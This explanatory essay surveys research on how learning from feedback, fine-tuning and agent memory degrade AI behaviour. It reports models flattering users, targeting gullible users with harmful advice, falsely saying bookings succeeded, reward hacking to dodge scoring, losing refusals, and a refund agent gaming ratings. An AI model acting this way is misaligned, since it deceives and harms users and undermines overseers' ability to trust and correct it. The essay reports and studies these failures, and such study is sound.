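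The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and here the users had only clicked on answers they liked. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their responses with other users'. The group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the new training signal, and a model trained to get approval should do well on a test that measures approval even if its advice is bad.

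Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking them, even when the A/B results were good.

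The loop ran only once before OpenAI stopped it. The flattery was obvious to many people, and their complaints helped. A model that misbehaved with only a few of them would have been harder to catch.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to go back to drinking. Ninety-eight will give a thumbs-up to honest advice, and the other two will give one only if the chatbot encourages them to drink. The chatbot gets 98 thumbs-up if it advises everyone honestly and two if it encourages everyone. It can get all 100 only by working out which two people want encouragement.

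Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would lead a model to this solution in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved kinds of response more likely and disapproved kinds less likely, and the updated model began the next round.

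In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, and the model learned to exploit this within a few rounds. One task was to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to use drugs, commit violence or steal.

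Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic. Only some would reward encouragement, and those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in other ways and didn't tell the model who was gullible.

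Two obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety-training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which the judge was less likely to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect much of the problem, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training.

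The models' written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

They found similar problems in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results were not limited to one model. But all these models are small by current standards, and no real people took part. Most importantly, the simulation assumes what real users would reward. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority has to behave as assumed. That seems plausible, because people may reward agreement, they may not see what an agent did on their behalf, and harm from advice often arrives long after they have rated it. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

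The GPT-4o episode supports part of the argument, since approval seems to have pushed a commercial model towards flattery, but it provides no evidence of targeting. OpenAI said that memory, which can give a model information about the user, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Paid raters are less exposed to targeting because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

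### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies trained systems on users' reactions long before chatbot developers did. Their ranking algorithms predict how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each post, and put the posts with the highest expected engagement first. Engagement is a proxy for what people value, but people also linger on posts they dislike.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the difference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm chose and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The recent posts served as a baseline because people choose whom to follow, and some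 choose angry accounts.

The researchers reported differences in standard deviations, which measure how much posts in the chronological feed normally vary. The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than the chronological ones. They also left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Users liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones (−0.18), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm simply showed people what they wanted.

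The same study also found, however, that users slightly preferred the ranked feed across all posts (0.06), and that it made them a little happier as well as angrier. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less hostility, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want would therefore reduce hostility but might make their feeds more one-sided, although the simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from.

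The study compared feeds at one moment, so it could not show that they were becoming more hostile. A loop could form if users react to hostile posts, the algorithm then shows more of them, and writers produce more because such posts get attention. But Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not measure the ranking's effect on what people write, so it doesn't settle whether such a loop exists.

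Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific loop in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, then estimated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm boosted tended to oppose users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

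Replies may explain it. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less closely, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally, and their data on individual engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

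Researchers can also run an audit with automated accounts, whose behaviour they control, instead of people. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 such experiments, which collected more than 280,000 recommendations. TikTok recommended systematically different, asymmetric mixes of partisan videos to accounts that began with Republican content and accounts that began with Democratic content. This is good evidence of what TikTok recommended, but automated accounts can't show how the videos would have changed a person.

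The best-known claim about feeds, that YouTube's recommendations draw ordinary viewers into extremism, is contested. Some early audits supported it. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, attributes the dispute partly to an algorithm change around 2019, after which YouTube seems to have begun steering some viewers away from extreme content. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar is a different kind of case, because people there were spreading hatred on purpose.

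There is fairly strong evidence, at least on Twitter, that engagement ranking favours divisive posts, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more extreme.

### Training on live conversations

A click carries little information, and most users never click. But their follow-up messages often reveal what was wrong with an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train directly on these messages.

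Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for yes or no only. The method shows the same model the complaint along with the original question and calculates how likely each piece of its answer would now be. For piece i of the answer, the training signal is

A(i) = log [ P(piece i, given the question and the follow-up) / P(piece i, given the question alone) ]

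Both probabilities also depend on the earlier part of the answer. If the word "water" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, the signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. A follow-up on an unrelated subject barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on 14,000 real conversations between users and other models. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and it also improved on the other main tests. They also used the method to train a smaller model with one simulated user at a time, each with particular tastes. After 50 interactions, the model's answers beat those it gave before training more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences, the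 model soon reversed its behaviour.

Such quick adaptation is useful if the user wants shorter emails. But an objection that an honest answer was discouraging is just as relevant to that answer and can produce just as strong a signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over repeated conversations. They suggest that adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up might help. Their experiments did not run the full loop with real users, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

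Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Jackson and colleagues report that in one comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Besides the invalid tool calls, they describe another reward hack. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

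In both hacks, the model's own action kept unfavourable evidence out of its training. An invalid call removed a likely failure from the data, and a clarifying question left no edit to score. The police urn works in a similar way, because police discover no crimes in a district they don't patrol.

Jackson and colleagues are still optimistic. They argue that real users with work to finish are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that every attempted hack becomes a bug report. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is easier to meet in programming than in personal advice. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer can run the code to see if it works. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged them to start drinking again may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and not regret it for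 months.

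## What happens when an AI model goes on learning after its first training?

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a weapon. Many models then go on learning. A hospital might fine-tune one on medical questions, and a software firm might let its coding agent keep notes on past jobs. Neither organisation wants to change what the model refuses, but experiments have repeatedly found that this kind of learning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when every example it learns from is harmless.

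In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers made both models more likely to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples was enough to undo much of the safety training.

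### Three harmless jobs in a row

Organisations often fine-tune the same model several times as their needs change. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. The tasks were completing computer code, summarising German-language articles and answering science questions, and the researchers tried all six orders. They then sent the models 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. On average, the share of harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B.

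The order made a large difference. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the requests after learning only the science questions, but to an average of 47.7% when it learned them after the other two jobs. Repeated training on one kind of material also made the models less safe. Three rounds on code alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral-7B and 22.9 in Llama-3-8B.

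In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a steadier decline when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5 and 43.6. It fell to 24.9 after further fine-tuning on finance and science. Here the order of the first three subjects hardly mattered. The score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from lost refusals.

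These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models revert more readily to their earlier behaviour, but they did not test any larger models themselves.

### Why harmless examples have this effect

The spam filter's formula can illustrate one way this could happen. Imagine a very crude chatbot that computes a refusal score

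s = g + d × x

and converts it into a probability of refusing, p, in the same way as the filter. Here x is how dangerous the request sounds, from 0 to 1. The number d is the chatbot's sensitivity to danger, and g is its general tendency to refuse anything. At the start, g is −4 and d is 7.

Its owner fine-tunes it on plainly harmless requests (x = 0), each paired with a helpful answer. Under the filter's update rule with a rate of 1, each example lowers g by p. It leaves d unchanged, because a request with x = 0 carries no information about how to treat dangerous requests.

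| Harmless examples so far | g | Refusals of plainly harmless requests (x = 0) | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous (x = 0.5) | Refusals of harmful requests (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 38% | 95% |
| 1,000 | −7.0 | 0.1% | 3% | 51% |
| 5,000 | −8.5 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 18% |

The chatbot is as sensitive to danger as before, but it is now so ready to answer that this sensitivity no longer makes it refuse. Its owner might well be pleased, because it has also stopped refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

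Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show the same pattern in real language models, although these models don't contain two such numbers. Llama-3-8B originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After three of the six training sequences, it refused an average of 11.1%. The fine-tuning therefore fixed one fault, the refusal of harmless requests, while creating a worse one.

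Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, point out that refusals are often stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal, and in a separate run with one fixed sentence about something else. It learned each response within about 100 training steps. They argue that a model trained this way learns to recite a string with little connection to the content of the request, and that later training can easily overwrite that response.

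In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless training examples most increase a model's harmful answers. An example's gradient determines how training on it adjusts the model's parameters, and it is large when the model's own answer would have been very different from the example's. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from a public collection of instructions. The share of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random selection, and to 5.8% with examples that had medium-sized gradients.

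Many of the large-gradient examples gave very short answers to questions that a chatbot would normally answer at greater length. This might help explain why Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models ended up worst when science questions came last, but neither team tested this.

### What it costs to put the refusals back

The most obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each job. In 350 of them a harmful request received a refusal, and in the other 150 a harmless request that sounded harmful received a helpful answer. The model then learned by reducing

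total loss = L(job) + β × L(replay) + α × D

L(job) measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the new job, and L(replay) measures the same for the 500 safety examples. D measures how far the model's scores for each possible next word on those safety examples have moved from the original model's. Setting β to 1 and α to 0 trains the model to give the supplied refusals. Setting β to 0 and α to 1 trains it to keep behaving as it originally did.

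The table gives averages over three orders of the jobs. "Needless refusals" are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful answers | Mistral-7B: needless refusals | Llama-3-8B: harmful answers | Llama-3-8B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three jobs, no remedy | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supplied refusals | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
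| With matching to the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on supplied refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral-7B then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. This may happen for the same reason as in the crude chatbot, where training it to refuse a harmful request raises both g and d and so makes it refuse more requests that merely sound harmful. Training the model to match the original had a much smaller side effect, but it preserved the original's faults, so Mistral-7B still gave harmful answers nearly half the time.

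The benchmark for needless refusals is deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversation. On an easier set, supplied refusals raised Llama-3-8B's needless refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while matching left them at 4.5%. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the replay set also cut Mistral-7B's needless refusals, by about 11 and 15 points in the two orders tested, but raised harmful answers by about 6 and 1 points. Scores on the three jobs were similar across methods, so a company that checked only those scores would miss these differences.

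Guo and colleagues tried to protect safety by limiting how the parameters could change. Their method looks for the directions of change that most affect a model's answers to 500 safety examples. It then removes those directions from each update. For a single direction v of length 1, the update g becomes

g′ = g − (g · v) v

If an update would move two parameters by (3, 4) and safety depends only on the second, then the safety direction v is (0, 1). Removing the part of the update that lies along v leaves (3, 0). In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about eight directions in each adjustable layer accounted for 90% of the measured effect. The full method loosens the restriction where safety seems less concentrated, penalises drift on the safety examples, and adds a short repair session if refusals fall too far.

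With these protections, the safety score was 85.2 after three subjects instead of 43.6, and 81.6 after five instead of 24.9. Performance on the specialist subjects was only slightly lower, at 61.4 after three compared with 62.7 without the protections. Mixing 10% safety data into the training kept the safety score at just 64.8. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado succeeded with a similar proportion, but the two teams used different models, safety examples and scores, and the contents of a replay set evidently matter as much as its size. Guo and colleagues' benchmarks did not include needless refusals, the main drawback of replay, so it is not clear whether their method avoids them.

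As a remedy, Bach and colleagues leave out the examples with the largest gradients. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in sequence and averaged the results over the four stages. Harmful answers fell from 36.7% with ordinary training to 10.2% with their method in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the same proportion of examples at random reduced harmful answers much less. The method needs no safety examples, but it requires 51% more computation. The main comparison also covers truthfulness and general ability, but again not needless refusals.

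Changing how models are first taught to refuse may also help. Zhang and colleagues replaced stock refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters this way, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The models still gave harmful answers to between 59% and 70% of harmful requests, compared with between 75% and 87% for those that had learned stock refusals. In the one model they checked for needless refusals, the new method caused about as many as the old one.

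### Bad code and broader misbehaviour

The emergent misalignment mentioned earlier is stranger than a loss of refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers contained recommendations of violence, dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans.

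The further-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions. The *Nature* version of the paper reports that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not in itself the cause. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it to teach a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. Another model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so far more often than the insecure-code model but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Complying with harmful requests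 is therefore a different failure from broad misalignment, and a test for one can miss the other.

The CoinRun agent's training levels fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In the same way, 6,000 examples of flawed code fit both "write insecure code" and "behave like someone who would do this to a user". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, gives some support for the second reading. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside the models that they linked to misaligned characters. Strengthening the main pattern increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. These findings explain much of what happens inside the affected models, but not exactly when training will produce the effect.

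The researchers chose these examples because they were bad, so the experiment alone doesn't show that an organisation would cause the same effect by accident. Anthropic found that reward hacking can spread to other misbehaviour. This is closer to an accidental case, because the model discovered the bad behaviour during training.

### Learning how to act, but not when to stop

Stored memories can also make a model refuse less often. In the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, they cut the refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. The measured rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests the agent no longer refused still did not produce the harmful result.

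In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in seven models. Their web-browsing agents built up experience from harmless tasks, then attempted the 100 harmful tasks in the BrowserART benchmark. At each step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant items from its memory. With a memory fixed before the test, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe compliance rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Claude's increase is only six tasks and would mean little on its own. But all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks, including one involving household tasks.

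Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so the cause might have been the amount of extra text rather than its content. To check, Zhao and colleagues took agents whose memories kept growing during use, removed the experience, and lengthened the agents' general instructions by the same amount.

| Model and test | Unsafe compliance without experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
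|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

Longer instructions barely changed the web results, which is good evidence that the content of the memories was responsible. For GPT-4o, retrieving more memories at once also made unsafe behaviour more common, even though each memory was harmless. The agents did not recover with more experience, and their safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

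Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that experience teaches an agent how to act but not when to refrain. When the agent succeeds at a task, it stores a useful procedure, such as how to open a container and put something in it. A memory built from harmless tasks contains many such procedures but no examples of stopping because a task was dangerous. The crude chatbot had the same problem, since its harmless examples taught it to answer but gave it no practice at refusing.

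The researchers tested this account by reading cases in which experience had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. On the web test, they attributed 50% of GPT-4o's changes to general procedures and 45% to steps that are harmless in most settings but risky in a sensitive one. In the remaining 5%, the experience had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a task that formatting errors had blocked. Formatting accounted for 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes on the household test. In the formatting cases, the agent may have become more competent rather than less cautious, and the original "safe" result was partly a failure to carry out the request.

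Shao and colleagues found a similar bias towards action in a system that redesigned its own working method. It searched for the procedure that scored best on coding problems and chose to make three independent attempts and combine them. With this procedure, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When the attempts differed, the final step could favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful one.

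### Changing what the agent remembers

Since no parameters change in an agent of this kind, its makers can try to repair it by editing its instructions or its memory. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of those lost, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. A similar reminder to the system that combined three attempts raised its refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%, far short of the original 36.3%. They report no figure for needless refusals in their main results.

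In practice, an agent will meet harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's history. When the memory recorded only how the agent had carried out these tasks, safety deteriorated further. When it included refusals, even alongside completed harmful tasks, unsafe compliance rose much less. But the agent then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Replay in fine-tuning has much the same drawback, although it changes the model's parameters rather than the text the model reads.

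Further training does not reliably fix the problem either. Shao and colleagues also studied a model with seven billion parameters that trained itself on coding problems it had written. Its safety declined even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before it trained itself.

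### Harm without a harmful request

Almost all of these experiments measure whether a system complies with harmful requests. They show that refusals can weaken without anyone intending it, but harm would usually still depend on a user with bad intentions. If a hospital's fine-tuned model never received a harmful request, it might become half as likely to refuse one without any patient noticing.

In a smaller group of tests, Shao and colleagues studied harm that nobody requested. In one, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and stored its experience. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request some time after round 50 and received a high rating. It had then begun to treat refunds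 as a way to get high ratings. No one had attacked the agent or changed its parameters, and the customer's rating may have been sincere. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

The same problem can endanger a user. When a user had been shot, a medical agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a history of past cases in its memory, offered only reassurance and suggested deep breathing. This was one of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance on which researchers tested seven models. In more than 60% of the cases, several leading models chose the action that had worked before over the interests of the user or the business. Without the memories, no model made an unsafe choice. Telling agents to treat the memories only as a reference reduced the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

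However, the researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the test shows what misleading experience can do to an agent but not how often agents accumulate it. The refund agent is better evidence of how often that happens because it gathered its own experience, though only from simulated customers.

Agents can also make mistakes by reusing tools they have written. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to find personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the program on medical records, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The program had suited the customer records, but the agent reused it without considering how the medical records differed. Shao and colleagues propose that another model recheck each tool whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting, but they have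 not tested whether this works.

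## Is a dangerous machine one that means to kill?

A customer-service agent that gives unjustified refunds to win good ratings costs its business money, but the loss is a side effect that does nothing to raise the ratings. When a chatbot falsely tells users it has booked their tickets, their false belief is the means by which it gets good ratings. Neither machine shows ill will, but a more capable chatbot of this kind would tell more convincing lies, while a more capable refund agent would gain nothing by losing more money.

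Harms can be sorted into five grades, from the least intention to the most:

1. Error. The machine fails at its own task, as when a spam filter puts a clinic's letter in the junk folder.
2. A side effect that the system does not represent. Netflix trained a recommendation system to predict what people would like, and binge viewing followed, although nothing in the system stood for that habit.
3. A side effect that the agent foresees and disregards. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car.
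4. Harm chosen as a means. The chatbot deceives a user to get a good rating.
5. Harm wanted for itself. Someone burns Alice's car because he hates her.

A machine is malicious only if it wants harm for its own sake, though one that chooses harm as a means to another goal also intends it. A machine could disregard a foreseen side effect if some part of it predicted the harm but its objective gave that harm no weight. The degree of intention doesn't determine the danger, because an error in a machine that controls a great deal can do more damage than malice in one that controls nothing.

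### A test of intent

Philosophers have no agreed definition of intention, and many researchers hesitate to apply the word to machines. One way around this problem is to ask how an agent's choice would change if its circumstances did, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) do in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, people intend a result of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result.

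The definition helps with a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander would divert it even if this didn't affect the man, so he does not intend the man's death. In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop short of the five only if it hits the man. Diverting it would save nobody if it missed him, so the bystander intends to hit him. People usually find diverting the trolley harder to justify in the loop version.

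Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. They object that Halpern's version can count people as intending outcomes they don't believe they can influence. In their own version, suppose an agent chooses action a over an alternative b. It intended outcome o if b would have been just as good for it, had b been guaranteed to produce o too:

U(b, with o guaranteed) ≥ U(a)

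U is expected utility, or how well an option does on average by the agent's own measure. Bob's fire, an example from their paper, shows how this works. In the invented numbers below, burning the garage is always a loss of 60 for Bob, and only his reason for doing it changes.

| Bob's reason | Burn the garage | Leave it alone | Leave it alone, but Alice's car burns anyway | Did he intend to destroy the car? |
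|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer will pay him 100 for the garage | 40 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Alice's rival will pay him 100 if her car burns | 40 | 0 | 100 | Yes, as a means |
| He values the loss of her car at 100 for its own sake | 40 | 0 | 100 | Yes, as an end |

If the car were going to burn anyway, Bob would still have a reason to start the fire in the case where he wants the insurance money. In the other two cases, he could stay at home and get what he wanted. To tell malice apart from harm used as a means, we also have to ask whether he would still want the car to burn if it gained him nothing else. Without the rival's payment, the Bob in the middle row would leave the garage alone.

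People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Under their full definition, what she intends is the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if it also provided them. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she receives but did not donate to get, and side effects that are almost certain, which lawyers sometimes treat as a form of intent.

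An experimenter can apply the test to a machine by changing its situation and watching what it does. Ward and colleagues show that this gives the same answer as a definition based on the agent's beliefs and goals, provided that the agent still finds the best action after the change. Learning machines often fail to do this. The chest-opening agent collected spare keys only out of a habit that had helped it while keys were scarce, but an observer might conclude that it valued them for their own sake.

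A machine could learn a harmful habit in the same way and keep it after it stopped being useful. The resulting behavior would look malicious, as do the violent recommendations of models fine-tuned on insecure code, but learning would be enough to explain it.

### A test car and a weapon

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

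The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops, and relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, but the operator had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

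The car's failure to recognise Herzberg was an error. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a surgical robot performs a risky operation and the patient dies. Even if the patient were certain to die without surgery, withholding it would still be worse than operating by the robot's measure, so the robot did not intend the death. Herzberg's death likewise served no goal of the car's. The pause before braking was different, because people, though not the car, had foreseen slower emergency braking and accepted it in exchange for fewer false alarms.

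The car was also not learning on the road, because its software was fixed for the trip. Several of the faults that the investigators described were design decisions rather than learned behavior. The death is therefore good evidence that a machine can kill without meaning to, but weak evidence that a machine can cause harm by learning the wrong thing.

Stauth reports that Dietterich listed self-driving cars and robots that operate weapons among the high-stakes uses in which algorithms may fail. Dietterich wanted systems to stay safe even when their AI components made errors. Uber's operator was supposed to provide that protection, but she was a poor safeguard against a rare failure during hours of uneventful driving.

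Somebody does mean to kill when an army uses an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy tanks, and the drone misclassifies a tractor as a tank and destroys it. The soldiers intended to kill a tank crew, not a farmer. Ward and colleagues use a related example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

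The drone's objective might be only to destroy objects classified as tanks. Nothing in the drone would then represent the farmer, or the crew of a real tank. Even when it worked perfectly and killed the people soldiers had decided to kill, the drone would have no intention to kill. Whether it "means to kill" is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The danger depends more on how often it misidentifies its targets and whether anyone can stop it in time.

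### Malice or competence?

The best-known statement that AI could be dangerous without malice comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his 2015 answers to questions from the public. A teacher wrote that software has no motives or evil morality and that the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresented his view, and that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A person who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. On the scale above, the ants' deaths are a side effect that the builder foresees and disregards.

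Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had made a similar argument in 2008. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but have another use for the atoms in their bodies. Such an AI might kill people to get those atoms, even though their deaths were not its goal.

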